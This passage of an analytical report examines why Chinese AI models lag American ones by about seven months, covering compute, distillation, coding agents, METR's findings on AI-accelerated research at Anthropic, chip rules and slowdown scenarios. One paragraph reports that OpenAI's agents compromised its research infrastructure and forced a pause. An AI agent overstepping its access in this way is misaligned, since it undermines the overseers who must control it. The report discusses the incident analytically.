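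Expert tasks are another obstacle. Doctors, lawyers and bankers have to describe realistic work and write the criteria for grading it, and contracts with them usually last at least three months. Most companies that build training environments sell them under exclusive contracts. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen of these companies and that OpenAI spends more than Anthropic on data overall. They also suspect that buyers acquire failed start-ups just for their private code, which offers programming tasks that no rival has. Chinese investors are trying to build cheaper domestic suppliers, but these will need time to find and train experts.

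Gradient Flow adds that the American lead in coding agents is large and doesn't seem to be closing. Moonshot's results for K3 suggest otherwise. The model scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On SWE-Marathon, it scored 42.0%, against 35.0% for Claude Fable 5. It trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by wide margins on research-level reasoning tests. One would expect this pattern if Chinese developers catch up fastest where they can build practice tasks, or if Moonshot tuned the model to tests of agentic work, so the results can't settle the matter.

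Lambert observed that the labs use students but are also desperate for Nvidia chips, so they don't behave as if labour could replace hardware.

### Where engineering ends and research begins

Engineering and research ideas are hard to separate in practice. Z.ai's switch to a slower function looks like a bug fix, but without it someone might have concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't work with sparse attention. Anyone who reads the GLM-5 report can now learn what Z.ai had to find out by experiment.

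Other choices remain guesswork even after publication. Timbers, who worked with Lambert at the Allen Institute, points out that Z.ai and Moonshot both change the randomness of the model's choices during reinforcement learning, but one recommends starting high and ending low, while the other recommends the reverse. Both may be right for their own models, in which case a third developer has to run its own tests. The benefits of systems work can also be uncertain. The sandbox service in *Sandman* (2026) started sandboxes faster than the alternatives, but paired runs didn't show that this made training any faster once it was under way. Engineers, like researchers, need chips to find out which improvements matter.

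The specialist models behind DeepSeek V4 are the hardest case to classify as either engineering or a research idea. Training one model on mathematics, coding and agentic work at once can improve one skill at the expense of another. In January 2026, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi described a way to avoid this. Separate teams train a specialist in each field. A general model then makes its own attempts at problems, and the training program rewards it, token by token, for agreeing with the relevant specialist. DeepSeek used the method in April with more than ten specialists, and so did Nvidia in June.

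This was a new training method, so it counts as research. But according to Interconnects, one of the main reasons for it is organisational, since it lets many teams work in parallel. Nvidia also found that specialists with very different training didn't combine well, partly because its teams had developed the specialists and the general model at the same time. Although the idea spread within months, each company still had to work out how to coordinate its own teams.

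Classifying work by what it requires and whether rivals can copy it is more useful than classifying it as engineering or research. Sandbox software takes mainly people and ordinary computers, and rivals can often download it. A private collection of expert tasks takes money and time, and rivals can't download it. Finding the right amount of randomness takes AI chips, and the answer may not apply to another model. Chinese developers are least disadvantaged in the first kind of work and most disadvantaged in the last. If a shortage of chips holds them back, cheap and plentiful labour can offset part of the tenfold gap in computing power only while people can do much of the remaining work without many chips.

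## Whether AI coding agents shrink or widen the American lead

Coding agents are AI models that read files, write programs, run them and correct their own mistakes, often for hours at a time. They can now do part of the engineering work that Chinese labs give to their cheap and plentiful staff. Chinese developers should find it easier to keep up if everyone can get these agents, but American companies should pull away if they keep the best agents to themselves or if the agents need many chips to be useful. So far, agents have spread much faster than chips. The most likely result is that Chinese models stay about as many months behind while the difference in ability grows.

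### Agents that a follower can rent or download

Agents work best on tasks where someone can specify the result exactly, and a follower has many of these. A lab rebuilding a rival's published method has a description of the goal and often a way to check the result, neither of which is available to a lab inventing a new method. If agents speed up copying more than discovery, they help the follower more than the leader, as Epoch AI's asymmetry test requires.

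The way OpenAI's researchers use agents fits this argument. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) sorts their use by type of work. Writing code was the largest category in January. By August, technical help and monitoring training runs had grown a lot, but high-level planning was still a tiny share.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere with majority Chinese ownership. Chinese developers use Claude anyway, as the distillation campaigns show. There is no good public count of how many Chinese researchers use Claude simply to write code.

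Relying on Claude is risky for Chinese labs, though. A lab that builds its core software with a rival's agent lets the rival see what it is working on, as happened to MiniMax, and Anthropic can close the lab's accounts whenever it finds them. A model that the lab runs on its own machines is safer for sensitive work.

Chinese developers now have such models, and at least one is very good at the valuable skill of writing kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on an AI chip. KernelBench tests this skill by giving a model ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and having it write a version that produces the same results faster. In July 2026, scaling01 put Kimi K3 at the frontier on this test, alongside Claude Fable 5, which was only 37 days older.

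Kernels matter in research as well as in serving users. Testing a new model design takes a series of experiments, and plain PyTorch code leaves much of a chip's capacity unused. If one slow kernel takes 40% of an experiment's running time, an agent that makes it twice as fast cuts the total time by a fifth, so the same chips can run 25% more experiments. A lab short of chips would value that more than most labs would.

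The gain could be larger on Huawei's chips. Engineers have spent years tuning software for Nvidia's hardware, so there should be more waste left to remove on Huawei's. An agent that could move a lab's programs from one to the other would also weaken one of the main reasons Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia. But there is far less public Huawei code for a model to learn from, and a high score on KernelBench doesn't show that Kimi K3 can do this work for Huawei's chips. The argument is plausible, but there is still little public evidence for it.

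### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that agents speed up the leaders comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

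METR's public case rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

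METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

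Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival would learn little from a description of the speed-up if it came only from better models and more chips, so Anthropic evidently thinks some of it is know-how that others could copy.

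The speed-up is also easy to miss from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of unreleased models, and Anthropic's researchers can use those models first.

Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

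### What agents do at OpenAI, and what they cost

OpenAI followed its September report with a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) in November. OpenAI estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models.

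The weak result is some evidence against the view that agents will soon do the engineering for everyone. Serving code has to be correct and fast across many chips, and Chinese labs need such code to get more out of limited hardware. The result also seems to conflict with Kimi K3's success on KernelBench. The likely reason for the difference is that a kernel is a small, self-contained problem with an automatic check, while a serving system has many parts that can fail together.

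Agents still often need human help with longer tasks. OpenAI found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Even so, by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. Before June, it had used less agent time than human time.

All this is expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. For an organisation of 1,000 such researchers working 250 days a year, that comes to

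1,000 × 250 × $2,400 = $600 million a year

The true total would probably be higher, because a few people use far more than the median. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day. On the other hand, OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so the $600 million is a better guide to what a follower would pay to rent the same help than to what OpenAI spends.

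A Chinese start-up couldn't afford to spend this much. Z.ai spent $216 million on all its research compute in the year to June 2025, barely a third of that amount. The cost per person, $600,000 a year, is also three to six times what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek pays a junior researcher, so cheap labour would no longer keep a Chinese lab's costs low.

Even the largest known use of Claude by a Chinese company looks small by comparison. If the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba were as long as Lambert assumed Moonshot's and MiniMax's were, they would have cost roughly $0.5–1.2 million at Wu and Zhou's price for agent use of Claude Fable 5. The median OpenAI researcher now uses that much AI in 200 to 500 working days. Anthropic may have missed a lot of traffic, but it must have missed nearly all of it if Chinese labs are renting as much AI help as OpenAI uses.

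Using DeepSeek's V4 Flash instead of GPT-5.6 Sol could cut the $600 million bill to $16 million, based on the two models' costs per task. But V4 Flash is a weaker model, and the saving soon disappears if researchers have to check and redo its work. Kimi K3 is closer to the American models in ability but would save very little.

A lab's use of agents is limited by chips as well as money, since agents run on the same scarce chips that the lab needs for training and for serving customers. Chinese labs are at less of a disadvantage here than usual, because agents spend most of their time generating text, which suits the H20 chips in Chinese data centres.

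### Ideas still need experiments

A researcher who can write ten times as much code still needs chips to find out which ideas work. In *2028*, Anthropic bases its case for a lasting American lead on this point. It argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" because more chips allow more experiments, experiments produce better methods, and better models help run the next round of experiments.

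Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. Growth in hardware contributes part of a model's progress, and that growth hasn't sped up. For overall progress to double, methods must therefore improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in finding new methods:

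rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

If only labour changes, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers now get about ten times as much done. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, said about twelve times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much of the credit. When researchers can test more ideas, their employer has a strong reason to give them more chips to test them on. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments are a separate use of chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

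labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If Anthropic increased labour and chips by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the part of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI. That lowers AI's share of the whole speed-up from 80% to 44%. This assumes that the price of each chip doesn't rise as a company adds more. If it does rise, Anthropic would have added fewer chips, and AI would account for more of the speed-up.

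The same equation implies that better agents make a follower's shortage of chips matter more. If agents make every lab's researchers four times as productive, a leader that also quadruples its research compute improves its methods four times as fast as before, while a follower whose research compute stays the same improves them only 2.1 times as fast. If agents make researchers ten times as productive and the leader's research compute also grows tenfold, the figures are 10 and 3.5.

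Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues instead that Anthropic has already roughly doubled its pace through extra labour, without a shortage of compute holding it back. That rules out the strictest version of the view that experiments are the bottleneck, though compute could still become one later. It would also mean that Chinese labs could speed up on their existing chips. But Davidson assumes that only labour has grown faster, which Tadepalli disputes. Anthropic hasn't settled the dispute, and according to Bot Mutiny, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

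Events at OpenAI suggest that even a company with many chips has more experiments to run than its chips can handle. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power that researchers allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. They moved chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI reports that each active experimenter was running more experiments in August than at any time since January 2025. It cautions that its computing power had also grown a lot, so coding agents may not explain the whole increase.

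### More code, little more software

Even in work that doesn't require AI chips, output can rise far less than activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. They studied ordinary software, and an AI lab may be better at turning code into results. Still, their findings are a good reason not to use lines of code or agent hours to measure how fast a lab is progressing.

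Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) gives reasons to expect the same in AI research. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's prediction error, but the best researchers make many changes work together without damaging anything else. Each added agent also helps less, because agents tend to have the same ideas and a person has to direct them. Lambert thinks many researchers can use three or four agents, some can use 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Finally, somebody has to decide which projects get the chips, and companies won't soon hand that decision to a model.

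Lambert illustrates the second point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If agents can do a share p of the work and do it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If agents can do 60% of a lab's work, and the leader's agents do that part ten times as fast, the whole job goes 2.2 times as fast. If the follower's agents do it only five times as fast, the whole job still goes 1.9 times as fast. Much better agents add little overall speed once the remaining 40% takes most of the time.

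Lambert wrote this to explain why AI research won't suddenly run away from human control, but it is also a good argument that followers can keep up. Its weakness is that the remaining 40% includes waiting for experiments, and a lab with more chips waits less. Lambert also expects two or perhaps three labs to pull ahead of everyone else. METR's later findings count somewhat against the expectation that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, since a doubling of pace within about a year is a lot of acceleration for a process full of friction.

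### From a speed-up to a lag

Whether agents shrink or widen the lead depends mostly on whether followers get the speed-up too. The table assumes that the follower is seven months behind and the leader doubles its pace today. It shows their positions a year later, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Who gets the speed-up | Distance between them | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
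|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 7 months | 7 months |
| Both, at once | 7 | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |
| The follower, but seven months late | 14 | 7 months | 7 months |
| The follower, but only half of it | 13 | 6.5 months | 8.7 months |
| The leader alone | 19 | 9.5 months | 19 months |

If the speed-up spreads at once, the lag halves because both sides progress twice as fast. Under the lag formula, a tenfold compute gap produces a lag of 11 months when the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and five and a half months when it grows 144-fold. The follower's models would be no closer to the leader's in ability, but they would reach each new level much sooner.

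If the leader keeps the speed-up to itself, the forward-looking gap grows by a month for every month that passes. The backward-looking gap doesn't grow for the first seven months, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. After that, it grows by half a month each month.

The case of a late speed-up is perhaps the most realistic. Let L be the old lag, s the leader's new pace as a multiple of the old one, and d the number of months before the follower speeds up equally. Once the follower has passed the level at which the leader sped up,

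new lag = (L + (s − 1) × d) / s

If Chinese labs had to wait until their own models were as good as the ones that sped up the leader, d would equal L. The lag would stay at seven months, because the labs would repeat the leader's progress with the same delay. The gap in ability would still double, from 7 to 14 months of progress at the old pace.

Chinese developers could shorten the wait by renting American agents. If it fell to three and a half months, the time between Anthropic's staff getting Mythos Preview and the public getting Fable 5, the new lag would be just over five months. Even a perfectly enforced ban on Chinese use of American agents would therefore add less than two months to the lag, as long as Chinese developers could build equivalent agents seven months later. A ban would matter more if they couldn't, or if the leader's pace much more than doubled.

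With too few chips for experiments, the follower instead gets only half the speed-up. After a year the backward-looking gap has shrunk slightly, to six and a half months, even though the follower has fallen much further behind. Judging the race by that figure would therefore give the false impression that China was catching up.

### Who has sped up so far

The recent record doesn't look like a speed-up confined to one country. In July, scaling01 fitted a trend in ECI points per year to each leading developer's models. Anthropic was improving by 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and by 18.1 without it. Z.ai came next with 16.2, followed by OpenAI with 14.3 and Moonshot with 13.8. Each trend depends on a small number of models, but Anthropic's rate exceeded OpenAI's by about as much as it exceeded those of the Chinese labs.

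The measured lag suggests the same thing. If American developers had run at double speed since October 2025 while Chinese developers kept to their old pace, an initial lag of seven months would have grown to ten and a half by December 2026. Most estimates for 2026 are shorter. But these estimates compare released models, and much of Anthropic's acceleration showed up in models it hadn't released. AI's contribution also seems to have become large only during 2026, so a speed-up limited to the leaders might not show in the estimates yet.

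American companies also sometimes have to slow down for safety. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. A pause like that shortens the lead by at most two weeks, and a Chinese lab with equally capable agents would face the same dangers. But if American companies have to pause more often as their agents improve, some of the time the agents save will go into keeping them under control.

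Chinese labs therefore probably get much of the coding help that agents can give, a few months late, but much less of the help that depends on running more experiments. That puts them between the late speed-up and the half speed-up in the table, with a backward-looking gap of about seven months and nearly twice as much distance to make up as before.

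## How the explanations can be tested against each other

Nearly every explanation is consistent with a lag of about seven months, so the size of the lag isn't enough to choose between them. They differ more in what they predict would happen if conditions changed. The table treats each explanation in turn as the main cause.

| Main cause of the short lag | If the compute gap widens | If distillation stops | If American labs slow down | If American labs keep their best models private |
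|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns to compute | Lag grows about three months per doubling | Almost no change | Chinese labs keep their pace and catch up | True lag stays the same |
| Flattering benchmarks | Lag grows on private tests first | Public and private results move closer together | Chinese labs catch up on public tests before real work | Published comparisons flatter them even more |
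| Know-how that spreads quickly | Little change while methods leak | Little change | Chinese progress slows too | Lag grows, because rivals can't see what works |
| Efficiency learned under scarcity | Little change at first | Almost no change | Chinese labs keep their pace and catch up | Little change |
| Distillation | Little change while access lasts | Lag grows within a model generation or two | Chinese progress slows as the gap closes | Lag grows |
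| Engineering that needs few chips | Lag grows as practice takes more compute | A modest delay | Chinese labs keep their pace and catch up | Little change |

Few people think only one of these explanations is right. Anthropic, for example, says Chinese labs stay close because of their talent, loopholes in the chip controls and distillation. The useful evidence is therefore how much the lag grows or shrinks after each of these factors changes, though benchmark scores alone won't show why it did. SCSP likewise says the narrowing up to January 2025 could have come from Chinese engineering, distillation or both.

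### Companies under the same rules

Comparing companies within one country holds some of the other factors constant. ByteDance and DeepSeek face the same export controls, hire from the same universities and can access American models in the same ways, but ByteDance has about ten times as much compute. The estimates in the next table are rough, and the predicted lags are based on the same assumption as before, that the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

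| Developer | Compute, in B300 equivalents | Lag predicted from compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.8 million | none | GPT-6 Astra: 57 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index |
| Anthropic | about 1.8 million | none | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 on the same index |
| ByteDance's Seed team | 350,000 (180,000–690,000) | 8 months (5–11) | probably behind Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 (20,000–64,000) | 19 months (16–22) | V4-Pro about 8 months behind in CAISI's tests |

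Compute alone probably doesn't determine which Chinese company has the best model. If it did, ByteDance would, and its models would be 11 months ahead of DeepSeek's. But in July, Chris McGuire judged in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that the most capable Chinese model was likely Kimi K3, which is made by Moonshot, a much smaller company than ByteDance.

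DeepSeek is the outlier. Its eight-month lag corresponds to an effective compute ratio of about 5, but OpenAI has 51 times as many chips, so DeepSeek does as well as if it had about ten times its actual compute. For China as a whole, that multiple was only two to four.

Much of that tenfold factor probably comes from how the companies use their chips. V4-Pro's pre-training took about a seventh as much compute as GPT-5's, a far smaller gap than the one between the companies' fleets. DeepSeek has fewer customers to serve and can give a larger share of its hardware to its main model. American fleets were also growing quickly, so the ratio between the fleets was smaller when DeepSeek trained V4-Pro.

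ByteDance has a large consumer business to run. The research firm Rhodium Group put ByteDance's annualised AI revenue at about $4 billion and DeepSeek's at $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). This eight-to-one ratio is not far from the ratio of their chips.

The same figures show that the national compute gap has its clearest effect on revenue. OpenAI ($40 billion) and Anthropic ($65 billion) together earn about ten times as much as the six largest Chinese developers in the comparison. That fits Heim's argument for RAND that export controls affect a whole industry more than a single training run. But Chinese companies also charge less and give away their model weights, which would hold down their revenue even if they had plenty of chips.

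Among American companies, compute predicts which ones lead better than it predicts how the rest rank. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar amounts and score within a point of each other. Google probably has more than either, but it trailed both on the Intelligence Index in October. Meta and xAI also own huge numbers of advanced chips, but neither had a model in the top six. xAI's earlier model, Grok 4, was also weak for its compute.

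Meta and xAI trail the leading labs, which is also hard to explain on the know-how view. They can buy any Nvidia chip, hire from the leading labs and read everything that Chinese developers publish. If only methods mattered and they spread within months, companies with this much hardware should be level with the leaders. Something else must be holding them back, perhaps customer data, private practice tasks or the difficulty of getting several hundred researchers to build one model.

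Among developers with little compute, the French company Mistral is the obvious comparison. It has a small fraction of OpenAI's chips, though because of a lack of money rather than export controls. If scarcity makes developers efficient, Mistral should be efficient too, and it also has freer access to American know-how than Chinese developers do. Yet the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in early December. Even Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, had a model almost three months further behind than Kimi.

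So a shortage of chips isn't enough to make a lab efficient. Chinese labs may have an advantage in how many engineers they can afford, how much they learn from one another or how much they distil, but the comparison with Mistral doesn't show which. Mistral is also only one company, and it may have made worse decisions.

### The arrival of Blackwell

Nvidia's Blackwell chips began filling American data centres while Chinese companies still couldn't import them. If the compute view is right, the lag should then have grown, though it is unclear by how much.

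IFP estimates that Blackwell has about a 1.5-fold advantage in training. This adds only two months to the predicted lag, and one good release can hide a difference that small. IFP expected the advantage to grow once developers used Blackwell's low-precision arithmetic, but it had not seen anyone do so on a large scale.

Blackwell chips also arrived in large numbers. China may acquire about 320,000 B300 equivalents in all of 2026, with a plausible range of 150,000 to 600,000. One campus that Oracle has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, is designed to hold over 300,000.

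The measured gap nevertheless shrank for a while. On the Epoch Capabilities Index it was about 9 points in November 2025, by SCSP's reading, and about 5 in July 2026, with Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. (Other estimates put both models a little lower, with about the same distance between them.)

This is not good evidence against the compute view, because Chinese developers did not go without the new chips. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive for developing K3. In July, Chen's *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026) reported that Moonshot wanted more Blackwell chips for a much larger successor. Moonshot would presumably not seek more chips if it believed clever methods could replace them.

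### The crackdown since September

American companies have made their models harder to distil since September, and in November the government restricted rented chips as well. The second change came so soon after the first that it will be hard to tell their effects apart.

The best early evidence concerns Z.ai. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation had partly caused a delay. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

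The rule came too late in November to be the main reason for missing that month's deadline. That points towards distillation, as does the insider's account. However, GLM-5.5 has four times as many parameters as the model Z.ai was already selling, and projects of that kind often run late regardless of US policy.

Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two or three trillion parameters. If outside tests confirm this, the result will support the view that a shortage of computing power pushes developers to use it more efficiently.

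*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays Reuters' report that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Moonshot's work, and that Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's latest models instead. Moonshot evidently values distillation enough to look for new sources. But it could still distill from other companies' models, and nobody has yet observed what happens when all the leading developers block distillation.

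The replacements may also be worse teacher models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only slightly higher than K3.1 Pro on the October version of the Intelligence Index, so Moonshot has less to gain from it, unless Argon is much stronger in a particular skill.

K3.1 Pro came out in October, after the crackdown had begun, and was closer to the frontier than K3 had been. This is weak evidence about the crackdown's effect, because Moonshot could have collected the model's training data months earlier. According to Constantin, Anthropic had attributed more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot by September, up from 3.4 million in February.

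### How much the chip rule could cost

The rule's threshold is low. According to KIberblick, a data centre outside the United States needs a licence for American chips if it provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek trained V3 in 55 days on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s. On 750 chips the same run would take

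55 × 2,048 / 750 ≈ 150 days

and V4-Pro's pre-training, with nearly three times as many operations, would take over 14 months. A company could rent below the threshold in several places, but training one model across distant data centres is difficult.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains on rented chips abroad. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses access to those chips entirely, which would delay Kimi K4 to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

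This difference between the two companies makes a fairly good test. Unnamed insiders at both say their company has lost access to useful answers from American models, but Moonshot stands to lose more compute. If Moonshot falls much further behind than Z.ai in 2027, chips are probably the main reason. If both slow down about equally, distillation becomes the better explanation. If both carry on much as before, that would favour efficiency and engineering.

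*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures. If China carries out that threat, the political conflict could spoil the test.

### Whether the lag will reach nine months

Ahmed's figure of up to nine months is a forecast of what the new restrictions may do. Sources disagree about how large the gap was to begin with. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives Mozilla's estimate of four months, while Freedom Frequency already put the American lead at six to nine months in November. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, said in October that the performance gap had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record. That percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores rise.

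By the lag formula, restrictions would have to cut Chinese developers' effective compute relative to the leaders by nearly two-thirds to put them nine months behind instead of four. ChinaTalk's central estimates put chips used remotely in other countries at 37% of China's total, and losing all of them would add a little over two months. Losing a twofold saving from distillation would add another three and a half months, and losing a threefold saving would add five. Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold saving is compatible with either.

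| What Chinese developers lose | Lag, starting from four months |
|---|---|
| All remote chips | 6 months |
| A twofold saving from distillation | 7 months |
| A threefold saving from distillation | 9 months |
| All remote chips and a twofold saving | 10 months |
| All remote chips and a threefold saving | 12 months |

A nine-month lag is therefore quite possible, but it would require either a large loss from distillation or substantial losses from both distillation and remote chips. Losing remote chips could have a bigger effect than the estimate in the table, because Chinese companies have used them for some of their most important training runs. Leaks and substitutes would make the effect smaller.

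Closed models reached K3.1 Pro's level on the Progress Index around 1 September 2026. If no Chinese developer has released a better open-weight model by the beginning of June 2027, the lag by that measure will have reached nine months simply because time has passed. Moonshot probably won't have K4 ready by then if its fears about overseas compute come true, so whether the lag grows that long may depend on DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

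### When the best models stay private

Anthropic ran a small version of another experiment when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an online discussion, puts the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 at less than two months, but the true gap at about six months if the model that Anthropic already had in February is included.

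The restriction's effect on Chinese progress is less clear. If Chinese labs relied heavily on answers from the newest American models, they should have slowed down after a few months without them. But the public got the similarly capable Fable 5 only two months after Mythos Preview's limited launch, and Moonshot announced K3 five weeks after that. Two months without those answers is too short to affect a model that takes most of a year to develop. A developer would have to withhold several generations in a row before the effect became visible, and outsiders trying to measure it would then no longer know how capable the most advanced models were.

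### What a slowdown would do

The other untested case is a slowdown in America, which technology leaders began calling for in September on safety grounds. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that policymakers considering one need to know how the gap would change, rather than how large it is today. If the leader stops, a follower that is six months behind and progressing independently will soon overtake it, but a follower that has relied on the leader's work may slow down as well.

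tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased RL environments, espionage and returning researchers, and the help that American models give to Chinese developers. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to stop.

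A simple model shows why the split matters. Measure progress in months at today's pace, and suppose the follower is seven months behind. Let s be the share of its progress that is US-derived, and assume that this help shrinks in proportion to the gap, because there is less left to copy. Then

follower's monthly progress = (1 − s) + s × (current gap / 7)

Today that equals one month per month, so the gap is steady. The next table shows what happens if the leaders change course.

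| US-derived share of Chinese progress | American labs stop | American labs halve their pace | They halve their pace and cut off all help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | China catches up in 7 months | in 14 months | in 14 months |
| 25% | in 8 months | in 19 months | in 28 months |
| 50% | in 10 months | gap shrinks but never quite closes | gap stays at 7 months |
| 80% | in 14 months | gap settles at 2.6 months | gap grows |

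If American labs stopped completely, they would lose their lead within 14 months in every row of the table, because Chinese labs could keep copying what already exists. If they only slowed down, they would stay ahead as long as they still progressed faster than Chinese labs could on their own. If half of Chinese progress comes from American work, cutting off that help would let American labs halve their pace without their lead shrinking.

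The model is crude because it treats smuggled chips like copied answers, although a chip keeps working after the leader stops, and because it assumes that Chinese labs wouldn't find substitutes. The share is also unknown. *America First* proposes measuring what proportion of each release by a non-American lab derives from the public capabilities of American models. If the proportion were high, coordination among American labs alone might slow the frontier and preserve their lead, though *America First* acknowledges that this is speculation.

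Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by comparing compute. A leading American lab may have 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, but its research might be only 1.9 times as fast, because research is hard to divide among more experiments and more AI researchers. On those figures, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with under a third of its research compute and use the rest for safety and security. The ratio of 3.5 fits ByteDance much better than DeepSeek.

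Parrack considers the objection that China could respond by pooling its chips. ChinaTalk puts the national total at about 1.1 million B300 equivalents, so OpenAI would have only 1.6 times the computing power of a single Chinese project and would do research about 1.3 times as fast. Espionage is a stronger objection. Parrack concedes that the lead is "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal the weights or secrets behind it, and counts time to secure American labs as one of the benefits of going slower.

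The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on its size. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. If that means 2% less effective compute, the lag formula gives a loss of about three days. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* argues that if the United States deliberately halved its pace, it would need restraint from China in return.

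By Parrack's count, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. Anthropic and others kept going, so these delays show how one company copes with a slowdown, but not what Chinese labs would do if all the leading American labs slowed at once.
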